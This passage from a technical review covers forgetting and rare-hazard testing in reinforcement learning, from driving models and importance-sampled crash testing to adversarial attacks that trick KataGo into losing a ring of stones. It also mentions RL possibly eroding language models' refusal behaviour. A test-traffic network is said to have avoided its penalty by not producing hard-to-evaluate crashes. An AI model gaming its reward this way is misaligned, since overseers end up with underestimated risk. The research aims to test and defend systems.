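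Measuring retention and relearning speed requires separate tasks and a definition of mastery, which a single game may not provide. Ashley and colleagues recommend measuring at least pairwise interference in such cases, but this measure also ranked optimizers inconsistently. Plain gradient descent had the worst pairwise interference on one control problem and did well on another. In both problems, the network only estimated values for a fixed policy, so the results may not carry over to agents whose learning changes the data they collect.

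For a rare hazard, retention usually matters more than relearning speed, because even an agent that relearns quickly can't start until it meets the hazard again. Relearning speed matters more when the agent can practise safely, as in a simulator. In the robot task, fine-tuning alone did badly on both measures. Wołczyk and colleagues calculated a score that is 0 if the old skill gives no advantage over training from scratch and 1 if the agent succeeds throughout training. For pushing an object around the wall, fine-tuning alone scored 0.17 after two unfamiliar stages and 0.00 after four. Imitation on stored states scored 0.97 both times.

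Averaging over all updates can hide damage. If 90 updates each improve an agent by 1 point and ten each make it worse by 9, the average change is zero. Liu and colleagues therefore average only the worst 10% of updates, which gives a loss of 9 points in this example. They define interference as a drop in the policy's return, which they estimate by running the policy from sampled states before and after an update. This measures the agent's behaviour directly, but it requires a simulator and many runs.

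### Forgetting in larger models

Some recent results seem more favourable to reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning on language and robot models. When both methods performed similarly on a new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting depended on how far the fine-tuned policy had moved from the original, measured by the KL divergence on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original policy because it reinforces answers the model already gives, whereas supervised examples can pull the model far away.

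Shenfeld and colleagues show that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but it can still forget a lot, so their finding is consistent with the NetHack and robot results. Their explanation also fits both kinds of gap. A flawed copy of an expert needs only small corrections in close states, so a penalty that keeps it near the old policy can work well. In a state coverage gap, the agent must behave very differently from the old policy in close states to complete the task at all, so even the nearest successful policy may be far away.

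*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes forgetting as a major difficulty for robot models that combine vision, language and action. It cites VPT, an earlier agent that learned to play Minecraft from videos. When VPT's developers fine-tuned it without a penalty for departing from its original policy, it made progress at first and then collapsed. The paper also discusses low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In robot models, this preserved much more of the original vision and language abilities than training all the weights did. Wołczyk and colleagues had not tested low-rank adaptation or models with more than a billion weights, so it's still unclear how well such models keep skills for states they reach only late in a task.

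## Driving models that get worse with more training

Low-rank adaptation did not stop a driving model from losing skills during reinforcement learning. In *MindDrive*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the model in a simulator and tested it after every round of practice. It drove best after two rounds, but after five it completed fewer routes than before reinforcement learning began.

### What MindDrive practised

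MindDrive uses camera images and a navigation instruction to plan a path and speeds for the car. Its smaller version uses a language model with half a billion parameters and two sets of added weights. It uses one set, the Decision Expert, to choose among seven speed actions, such as slowing down, and six path actions, such as changing lanes to the left. It uses the other, the Action Expert, to turn that choice into a trajectory.

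Both experts first learned by imitating recorded driving. Reinforcement learning then trained the Decision Expert while the Action Expert stayed fixed. The model earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding, running a red light, leaving the route or ignoring a stop sign, any of which ended the attempt. Fu and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from the current policy's own data and limits how much each update changes the policy. They added a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained policy.

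The model practiced on 44 routes, chosen because it tended to fail them after imitation learning but could complete them when it sampled varied actions. In each round, or epoch, it drove these routes and trained on the results. The buffer was then emptied, so no data carried over to the next round.

The test was Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes that includes the practice routes. The driving score measures how much of a route the car completes, with deductions for infractions. The score rose from 75.85 to 78.04 after two epochs, then fell to 73.69 after five. The table shows the success rates.

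| Skill | Share of benchmark | Share of practice routes | Success before practice | After 2 epochs | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All routes | 100% | 100% | 49.3% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Merging | 28.1% | 36.4% | 30.3% | 32.9% | 28.4% |
| Overtaking | 15.8% | 22.7% | 66.7% | 75.6% | 48.9% |
| Emergency braking | 21.1% | 13.6% | 60.0% | 68.3% | 61.1% |
| Giving way | 3.5% | 2.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
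| Traffic signs | 31.6% | 25.0% | 56.9% | 57.9% | 55.4% |

### Forgetting or another kind of overtraining?

Fu and colleagues attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting. In their appendix, they suggest more cautiously that many updates on recent driving may have made the model overfit to it and lose its broader understanding of scenes.

Some of the results support this. The model was worse at overtaking after practice than before it. After two epochs, the success rate was 55.1% with the KL penalty and 46.7% without it, lower than the imitation-trained model's 49.3%. When one set of weights handled both decisions and trajectories, training the decisions made the trajectories worse, which looks like interference.

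A KL penalty makes training steadier, so its benefit doesn't prove that forgetting was the problem. The policy could also have become too specialised in the 44 practice routes, or poor value estimates could have pushed it in the wrong direction. Fu and colleagues blame inaccurate value estimates for the slight drop after the first epoch. Comparing success on the practice routes and the other routes at every epoch would help test for overfitting, because an overfitted model should keep improving on the routes it practises. They report this comparison only for the model at its best, when success had risen from 29.6% to 38.6% on the practice routes and from 54.7% to 59.4% on the rest.

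Chance probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The success rate fell by 10 percentage points, while the standard error is about 3.4 points for 220 routes and a rate near 50%. But the scores all come from one training run, and another run might peak at a different epoch.

There is no sign that the skills with the least practice suffered most. Overtaking had a larger share of the practice routes than of the benchmark, yet its score fell 27 points from its level at two epochs. Emergency braking had a smaller share and fell 7 points. Giving way was the rarest skill and fell 10 points, but that drop may come from a single route, since scores for that skill mostly move in steps of ten. The categories are also too broad to show what happened to unusual hazards within them. For example, a model could get better at ordinary overtaking but worse when an oncoming car appears late.

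### When practice concentrates on the hard cases

In *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve an imitation-trained driving model on the hardest 1% of its training cases, then counted how many individual test cases got worse. Because this training data narrowed towards difficult situations, the model risked getting worse at ordinary driving.

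Repeated reinforcement learning lowered the driving score by 3.1 to 7.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines safety, comfort and progress. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning without continued imitation raised the score from 87.0 to 87.9. The car avoided collisions more often but made less progress. With continued imitation, the score rose to 89.7 and progress also improved. Liu and colleagues interpret the low progress as overfitting and forgetting, though rewards that favour caution can also make a policy overly cautious.

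The remedy freezes the original model and trains several sets of low-rank weights for hard cases. If the outputs from these sets disagree too much, the car goes back to the original model. This raised the score to 91.6, and the share of cases that got worse was 41% lower than with full reinforcement learning fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation also limited forgetting but left more hard cases unsolved than any other method tested.

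### Measuring what models notice in rare scenes

Developers build driving systems on general vision-language models partly because these models have already learned about unusual objects that seldom appear in driving data. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used rare scenes to measure how much of that knowledge remains after training on driving data.

They listed the elements of about 200,000 scenes, such as road conditions, vehicles and animals, and gave each element e a rarity score:

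r(e) = log((N + α) / (n_e + α))

where N is the number of images, n_e is the number that contain the element, and α is a small positive constant. With N = 200,000, α = 1 and natural logarithms, an element found in half the images scores 0.69, and one found in 20 images scores 9.16. An image's rarity is the sum of its elements' scores, multiplied by

(k + 1) / (k(1 − b + b n / n_avg) + 1)

where n is the number of objects in the image, n_avg is the average number, and k and b are constants. This stops a crowded but ordinary street from ranking as rare. With k = 1.5 and b = 0.75, an image with twice the average number of objects keeps 69% of its total.

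Mao and colleagues took the roughly 2,500 highest-ranked images, had a large vision-language model describe them, and checked the descriptions by hand. They kept 1,000 images for the test. Another 180,000 scenes, with 900,000 questions and answers, form a training set. In the test, models describe a scene, answer questions about traffic and name noteworthy objects, but they don't drive. For the object-naming task, a language model gives 1 point for each object the tested model clearly perceived, 0.5 for a vague mention and 0 for a miss. The tested model's recall is its average score, and its retention rate is its recall after fine-tuning divided by its recall before.

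Published driving models retained between 30% and 74% of their original recall. The best of them, RecogDrive, scored 41.3 out of 100, while the general model it was built on scored 55.2. In Mao and colleagues' own experiments on a three-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning could improve one ability while damaging another.

| Model | Traffic questions | Object recall | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
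| Before fine-tuning | 28.7 | 36.8 | |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 35.4 | 23.6 | 64.3% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 22.3 | 23.8 | 64.6% |
| Drive Expert Adapter | 41.0 | 29.0 | 79.0% |

Low-rank adaptation preserved hardly more of the model's original abilities than training all the weights did, although it had preserved much more in robot models. The paper's remedy, the Drive Expert Adapter, also freezes the original model, but adds learned prompts chosen to suit the question and several sets of low-rank weights that specialise in different situations. A small network controls how much each set contributes. The adapter gave the best answers about traffic and the highest retention, but the model still detected fewer rare objects than it had before any driving training.

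That loss occurred even though the original weights had not changed. Removing the added parts would restore the original model exactly. The knowledge was still there, but the combined system used less of it. Liu and colleagues' system can likewise switch back to its original model, though this helps only if it detects when to switch.

The prompt gives models no hints about what to look for, so a model that has learned to give short answers may score lower on recall because it leaves out objects it detected. All 1,000 test images show rare scenes, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether recall fell less in ordinary ones.

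In their own experiments, Mao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of questions and answers. RecogDrive also had a reinforcement learning stage, but the benchmark doesn't separate its effect. The evidence that training on common driving data can reduce a model's ability to notice unusual things is still relevant to reinforcement learning. The results provide no evidence about the data loop, because the training set was fixed.

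### Asking an expert for help

An agent can meet a hazard many times and still not learn to handle it. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on a simulated street where a parked truck hides a pedestrian until the person steps into the car's path. Neither agent had met such a situation in earlier training. One, a variant of the deep Q-network that learned by trial and error, collided at first and still collided after extended training.

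The other agent could hand control to an expert, in this case a policy trained on human demonstrations and corrections. It decides when to do so by calculating a number called fear:

F = βc + (1 − β)u

where c is the predicted probability of a safety violation, u is the uncertainty of the prediction, and β sets the balance between them. The expert takes over when F exceeds a threshold that falls as situations become less familiar:

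τ = τ_max − ρ(τ_max − τ_min)

Here ρ rises from 0 to 1 as the agent makes larger errors in predicting what happens next. Suppose β = 0.5, c = 0.2 and u = 0.6, so F = 0.4, and the threshold can range from 0.3 to 0.6. In a familiar situation with ρ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.54, which is above F, so the agent keeps control. In an unfamiliar situation with ρ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.33, which is below F, so the expert takes over.

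The agent then imitates the expert's actions, weighting each one by exp(Q_expert − Q_agent), where the two Q-values are its estimates for the expert's action and its own. An expert action that the agent rates 1 point above its own gets a weight of 2.7, and one it rates 1 point below gets 0.37. This could cause trouble in rare states, because an agent that overrates its own dangerous action gives less weight to the demonstration that would correct it.

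With the expert's help, the agent's reward rose more steadily and it kept a longer time to collision. Hu and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't give a table of collision rates. They compare the guided agent only with one that had no expert, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from calling the expert at the right moments. The failure of trial and error is consistent with the slow learning seen earlier in agents that almost never choose the right action.

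Hu and colleagues ran a second test on recorded traffic that they altered to make other drivers more dangerous. They trained on 400 scenarios and tested on 100 others, with five runs per method. In the dangerous versions of the test scenarios, a standard reinforcement learning agent collided 43.8% of the time, compared with 29.0% for an agent that predicted danger but had no expert, and 13.2% for the guided agent. Predicting danger therefore seems to account for part of the improvement, although the methods also differ in other ways.

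On a real wheeled robot, the guided agent reached its goal in all 80 trials across four obstacle courses. A version of DAgger, which also learns from an expert but doesn't use the fear signal, succeeded in 70, and the standard agent in 47. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the expert data.

The fear signal can fail in the unfamiliar states where the agent needs it. Hu and colleagues estimate uncertainty by averaging several networks' estimates of their own uncertainty, but don't measure how much the networks disagree. In such a state, every network could give a wrong prediction with low estimated uncertainty. The researchers acknowledge that the signal may call the expert too late in highly unusual situations.

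*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) describes another way to use expert takeovers. A driving model first imitates the expert's corrections, then practises by reinforcement learning in reconstructions of the scenes where the expert took over, so those scenes stay in its training.

### The missing comparison

MindDrive's tests show that more reinforcement learning can make a driving model worse, and Mao and colleagues' tests show that supervised fine-tuning can make models detect fewer objects in rare scenes. The claim that reinforcement learning on a policy's own driving erodes its response to rare hazards first is an inference. The hidden pedestrian case can't test this inference, because neither agent could handle that hazard to begin with. Hu and colleagues also moved agents from one long route to another after 1,000 episodes, but they report only how well the agents adapted to the new route,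 not how much they retained of the old one.

The missing experiment would test one policy on the same hazards at successive checkpoints. The closest driving study is *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which updated two driving planners on seven groups of recorded scenes, one group at a time, and retested them in the same simulated scenarios. It used supervised updates and grouped the scenes by type, not by how rare the hazards were.

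In a test of 56 scenarios, updating all the weights of one planner made it fail 19 that it had passed and pass 4 that it had failed. Average scores hid much of the change, because a single update reversed the result in 26% to 29% of scenarios outside the group the planner was learning but lowered the overall pass rate by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. Not all of these reversals were forgetting, since two training runs with different random seeds also disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

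Training on one large group, labelled "stationary", harmed the other planner most. When that group came last and training updated only small added modules, the planner's driving score fell from 0.823 to 0.318 over the whole sequence. Replaying 512 stored examples from each earlier group kept the score at 0.828. When the stationary group came first, there were no earlier examples to replay and the score collapsed. Later updates reversed most of the drop, so a test only at the end would have missed it.

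Two studies trained reinforcement learning agents to park in simulation and retested their earlier skills throughout training. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a PPO agent practised four parking layouts in turn and became less successful at each one after moving to the next. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same with PPO, but an agent with a replay buffer kept its earlier skills as long as the buffer held enough old examples. In both studies, the researchers caused the forgetting by changing the task.

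To test directly whether a driving policy forgets how to handle rare hazards, researchers could start with one that already handles some of them and let it keep learning from its own driving. At regular intervals, they would test it on those hazards and on ordinary scenes, and record how often each kind had appeared in its recent data. They would need several training runs to distinguish forgetting from random variation. A second group of runs, with examples of the hazards kept in the training data, would show whether any loss of skill occurred because the hazards had disappeared from the data.

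## Making rare hazards frequent in training and testing

Ordinary driving produces rare hazards too seldom for developers to retest a driving policy on the same ones throughout training, so developers must create the hazards themselves. Suppose a hazard occurs once in 100,000 drives and the policy fails in 20% of those cases. The hazard then causes one failure in 500,000 drives, so random testing needs about 50 million drives to find 100 failures. If every test starts in the hazard, finding 100 failures takes about 500 tests.

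An average score would barely change if the agent became less competent in the hazard. If further training raised the failure rate in the hazard from 2% to 20%, the overall success rate would fall by only 0.00018 percentage points. If the same training cut failures in ordinary drives from 1% to 0.9%, the overall success rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points. That gain is more than 500 times the loss, so the new policy would look better.

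### What a clean record proves

A series of tests without a failure limits how high the failure rate can be, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100,000 flawless drives, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which is 15 times the example's rate of 1 in 500,000. Lowering this upper bound to 1 in 500,000 takes 1.5 million flawless drives. The bound applies only to the version tested, so the count starts again if training continues.

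Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that automated vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports one of their figures, that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3/n rule gives the same number.

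### Turning skewed tests into real-world rates

Tests that start in hazards produce far more failures than real drives do. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each test a weight:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ W(x_i) c(x_i), with W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

x_i is the situation in test i, and c is 1 if the policy failed and 0 if it didn't. P(x) is how often the situation occurs in reality, and q(x) is how often it occurs in the tests. Prioritised replay uses the same kind of weight, which cancels the extra influence of rare data. Although this was a drawback in training, it is the purpose of the weight in testing.

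Suppose half of 1,000 tests start in the hazard from the example, and the policy fails in 100 of those and in no others. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or 2 in a million, which is correct.

The estimate is unbiased only if the tests can produce every situation in which the policy might fail. Suppose a second hazard occurs once in 50,000 drives and causes the policy to fail half the time. It raises the true failure rate from 2 to 12 in a million, but if the tests never include it, the estimate stays at 2 in a million and looks just as precise.

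Including the second hazard very rarely is hardly better. If one test in 100,000 contains it, a series of 1,000 tests has only a 0.5% chance of including a failure it causes. In the remaining 99.5% of series, the estimate is still about six times too low. When the failure occurs, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 2,000 in a million. The estimates average out to the correct value over many series, but a developer usually runs only one.

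### Training the traffic to find crashes

In those examples, the testers already knew the hazard. A crash in traffic often develops from the moves of several vehicles, so staging one requires deciding which vehicle should do what, and when. Feng, Sun and colleagues (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023) trained a neural network to make this decision. The simulated drivers around the automated vehicle mostly behave like recorded human drivers, but at moments the network chooses, one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in.

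Rarity makes this network hard to train too, because nearly all the steps in its data have no bearing on a crash. Feng and colleagues call a state uncritical if none of the surrounding vehicles' possible moves would change the expected outcome:

v(s) = q(s, a) for every action a

where v is the value function and q is the Q-function. They delete the uncritical states from the training data and connect each remaining state directly to the next critical one. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and made the automated vehicle brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes and caused a collision. At ten decisions a second, 28 uncritical steps lay between the two moves. With those steps removed, the network can learn the value of the cut-in directly from the value of the lane change. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses the same shortened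 sequences and also starts training from critical states.

The deletions leave the average update unchanged because every action in an uncritical state leads to the same expected return, so the updates from that state average to zero and add only noise. Feng and colleagues proved that removing them cuts the variance of the updates at least in proportion to the share of steps removed, under an assumption that holds early in training. In one experiment, the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned 20 points for causing a crash. The method discarded 99.3% of the steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. The same learning algorithm made no progress when trained on all the data.

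Feng and colleagues identify critical states with a rough upper estimate of the chance of a crash within, for example, the next second. If this estimate wrongly marks a dangerous state as uncritical, the network learns nothing from that state.

To measure the crash rate, they trained a second version that chooses only the probability of a dangerous move by the most threatening vehicle. A test's weight is then the product of one factor for each step k:

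W = Π P(u_k | s_k) / q(u_k | s_k)

where u_k stands for the surrounding vehicles' moves. If human drivers would cut in at some moment with probability 0.001 and the test vehicle does so with probability 0.1, that step contributes a factor of 0.01. Steps with natural behaviour contribute a factor of 1, which keeps the product from varying wildly over a long drive.

The reward for this version penalises each crash more heavily the larger its weight. This favours tests that give precise estimates, but the network can also avoid the penalty by never producing crashes that are hard to evaluate. When the network trained on data from its own current policy, crashes it stopped producing disappeared from that data, and the tests underestimated the crash rate. The network had the same problem as the agents it was meant to check. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting all the training data with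 a fixed policy that made the dangerous move with a probability of 1%.

The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
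| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the 400-metre highway, the trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as natural traffic. After weighting, the rate of each type of crash agreed with the rate in natural traffic within the precision of the comparison. That precision was limited because, at the measured crash rate, the 234 million tests in natural traffic would have contained only about 37 crashes, so a rare type may have occurred once or not at all.

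The real car drove on an empty track among virtual vehicles and received their positions by radio, so these tests couldn't reveal a failure to see another vehicle. The tests also used simplified models of human drivers. The study varied only the traffic and the road layout, so its estimate leaves out crashes that happen only in other conditions, such as on ice. Feng and colleagues suggest adding conditions such as weather later.

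### Using the failures of earlier agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found failures without an expert's measure of danger. They recorded where agents failed during training, when failures were still fairly common, and trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To test the final agent, they drew thousands of random starting conditions, ran it only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated the process until the agent failed.

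One of their agents was a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing with the predictor found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. This took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. For a simulated racing car, the median was 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. The researchers also tried restarting the humanoid from every start that had led to a fall during training. This usually beat random testing, but it found no falls for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle those starts.

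The predictor's probabilities can be inaccurate as long as they rank the starts correctly. Suppose the chance of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of start x and h(θ) is the general weakness of agent θ. Then the hardest starts are the same for early and late agents, and early agents provide many more failures for training the predictor.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient when the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Forgetting creates this situation. If an agent has lost a skill that earlier versions had, the records show successes in the states where it now fails, so the predictor will tend to rank those states as safe. The search therefore can't replace retests on hazards that earlier versions handled well.

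As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) instead adapts what a tester learned from previous systems to the new one. In gridworld and driving tests, this could improve the search even when the systems failed in very different ways.

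Uesato and colleagues also measured 50 versions of the humanoid from successive points in training, running each for 160,000 episodes. Reliability didn't rise steadily from version to version, so the last one was not a safe choice. They attribute this to failures being so rare in the training data that training does little to reduce them. Forgetting would fit this pattern, as would the constant churn in a deep network's outputs. The researchers report a single failure rate for each version, which doesn't show whether the humanoid lost the ability to stand from particular poses.

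### Starting practice in the hazard

In a simulator, developers can also start some training episodes in a hazard. If 1% of episodes start in a hazard that normally occurs once in 100,000 episodes, the agent practises it 1,000 times as often and still spends 99% of its episodes on ordinary situations. These episodes generate new experience with the current policy, so the method works even after the replay buffer has discarded every example of the hazard. However, developers have to know about the hazard and be able to reproduce it.

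Using a related method, Uesato and colleagues trained their racing car on tracks with sharper turns than those in the tests, which cut its failure rate about 20-fold.

Extra practice with hazards can make a policy too cautious if it can't distinguish a hazard from an ordinary situation in time. Suppose the policy loses 1 point for slowing down beside a parked car and 100 points for a collision, which happens if the car pulls out and the policy hasn't slowed down. If one parked car in 1,000 pulls out, the policy loses an average of 0.1 points per car by keeping its speed, so that is the better choice. If one in ten pulls out during training, it loses an average of 10 points, so it learns to slow down for every parked car. If an indicator light shows which cars are about to pull out, the policy can learn to slow down only for those.

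### Curricula and adversarial traffic

The order of practice may also matter. *Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to train a driving agent, all starting from the same 400 recorded scenes and using the same number of training steps. One method replayed recorded traffic, and another moved from easy scenes to hard ones. A third, closed-loop adversarial training (CAT), changed other vehicles' paths to endanger the agent. The fourth followed a schedule derived from an evolutionary search, which compared mixtures of scenes by how well the resulting agents drove.

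The table gives averages over five runs on new scenes from two collections of recorded driving, Waymo and nuScenes.

| Training | Waymo success | Waymo collisions | nuScenes success | nuScenes collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 79.6% | 18.2% | 65.5% | 22.2% |
| Easy to hard | 81.0% | 15.2% | 66.5% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial traffic (CAT) | 81.6% | 16.2% | 66.5% | 20.0% |
| Evolved schedule | 85.4% | 13.2% | 69.2% | 21.9% |

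The evolved schedule moved from basic driving to smooth control, dense traffic and unusual road layouts, then ended with two calmer stages. Ye and colleagues describe the last stage as a way to retain abilities, but they didn't compare agents trained with and without it. Other scenes from both collections guided the search for the schedule, which may have given it an advantage. On nuScenes, its lead in success was about as large as the variation between runs.

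A fixed set of hard scenes becomes less useful as the agent learns to handle them. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, in which the attacking traffic keeps adapting to the driver. A model of natural traffic proposes several paths for another vehicle, and a quick geometric calculation estimates the return J that the driver would earn against each. The ideal attacker would choose path y with probability proportional to

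P_natural(y) × exp(−J(y)/τ)

The first factor is larger for realistic paths, and the second is larger for paths that lower the driver's return. If two paths are equally natural and their returns differ by 2τ, the attacker picks the more harmful one about 7.4 (e²) times as often. The traffic model then trains on pairs of paths to prefer the more harmful path in each pair, with a penalty for moving away from natural traffic. Training alternates between the attacker and the driver.

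Across six reinforcement learning algorithms with five runs each, drivers trained this way crashed in 15.9% of ordinary recorded scenes, compared with 20.9% for drivers trained on recorded traffic alone. They also completed more of their routes, so practice against attacks improved ordinary driving in this test. Against CAT's attacks, which were not part of their ADV-0 training, they crashed in 27.1% of scenes, compared with 36.8%. In dangerous scenes selected from real recordings, with other vehicles reacting to the driver, near misses fell from 90% to 63%.

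ADV-0 also improved two systems that plan a path before following it. The share of tests with a crash fell from 35.7% to 26.3% for one and from 39.6% to 30.5% for the other. According to the paper, these systems traded some efficiency for safety, although both completed more of their routes. When τ was set close to zero, the attacker almost always chose the most harmful path and the drivers got worse, probably because they faced attacks they couldn't yet learn from.

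An attacker can also create hazards that real drivers would never cause, and practice against those may teach the wrong responses. ADV-0's penalty for unnatural traffic limits this, and the paper proves a lower bound on the return in real traffic:

J_real ≥ J_attack − (√2 γ V_max / (1 − γ)) × √KL

where V_max is the highest possible value and KL measures how far the attacking traffic has moved from the natural model. With γ = 0.99 and V_max = 50, even a divergence of 0.0001 subtracts 70 points, while the drivers scored about 45 under attack. The bound is therefore too weak to guarantee anything useful at those settings, and the tests on real recordings are better evidence.

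*Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that builds dangerous scenes by adding road users or changing their paths one step at a time. The method penalises scenes that look unlikely compared with recorded data. These penalties remove absurd scenes but may also remove real hazards missing from the recordings.

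### Go programs and positions they seldom meet

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. KataGo learns by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

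The adversary led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. At 4,096 visits, well above the level needed to beat the best humans, KataGo lost 97% of games. It still lost 72% at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was over 99%, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise played poorly and lost to amateurs. A human expert learned the method from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

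These results show that KataGo lacked a skill, but not that it once had the skill and lost it. The strategy that beat the latest network worked poorly against a much earlier one, but the adversary had beaten that earlier network with a different version of the strategy. Each network seems to have had its own weaknesses, so the earlier one did not necessarily play such positions better.

An opponent can also make a rare state common. KataGo, a Go program, seldom reached these positions in self-play, but the adversary led it into them in almost every game.

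In December 2022, KataGo's developers added hazard resets to its training, starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it learned a variation of the attack that won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

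Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained adversaries.

| Defence | Adversary's wins | KataGo-style program's visits |
|---|---|---|
| A year of self-play that included games from attack positions | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 81% | 512 |
| A different type of neural network, a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

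The 91% result came from a new attack in which KataGo gave away two stones and the rules then prevented it from recapturing. The other two adversaries used variations on the ring. The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the second defence won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 visits, although another adversary still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

In the nine rounds of training, 18% of the program's games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. With enough search, each new version usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest one. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the program's training data, which still included games from every earlier round. The adversaries could still beat earlier versions of the program even though their own old data dropped out of training after one round, probably because their new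 strategies also worked against those versions.

The vision transformer was also vulnerable, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, since a program that only faces an opponent like itself may never explore such positions. The program needed little computation to learn to stop any one fixed attack, but finding new attacks to practise against took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

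## Language models: what reinforcement learning narrows and what it preserves

A language model trained by reinforcement learning generates its own training data, as KataGo did in self-play, but developers choose every prompt it starts from. The state is the prompt plus the text so far. An action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. The visited states are the training prompts and the answers the model samples for them. A state can be rare because no training prompt leads to it, or because the model has stopped writing the text that leads to it.

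Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer to a maths or coding problem and gives 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the model has no difference between them to learn from. For a problem the model solves 1% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in 92% of groups.

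Saying that reinforcement learning narrows a language model can mean that its answers become less varied, that it loses abilities the training prompts don't exercise, or that it loses safety behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. There is strong evidence that answers become less varied. The evidence is mostly against a general loss of abilities and mixed on the loss of safety behaviour.

### Entropy collapse

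Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and coding problems. Entropy fell towards zero in every run that had no measure to prevent it. On average, 73% of the fall came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps, along with 76% of the improvement in accuracy. The accuracy R followed the entropy closely:

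R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b are fitted for each model and dataset. When the entropy reaches zero, the formula predicts a ceiling of b − a. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the final accuracy 200 steps later to within about 0.5 percentage points in maths and 1.9 in coding. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that studies with other models or data have found different patterns.

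Their analysis also explains the fall. In a simplified model with a separate parameter for each action, an update changes an action's score (the number from which the model calculates its probability) by

η × π(a|s) × A(s, a)

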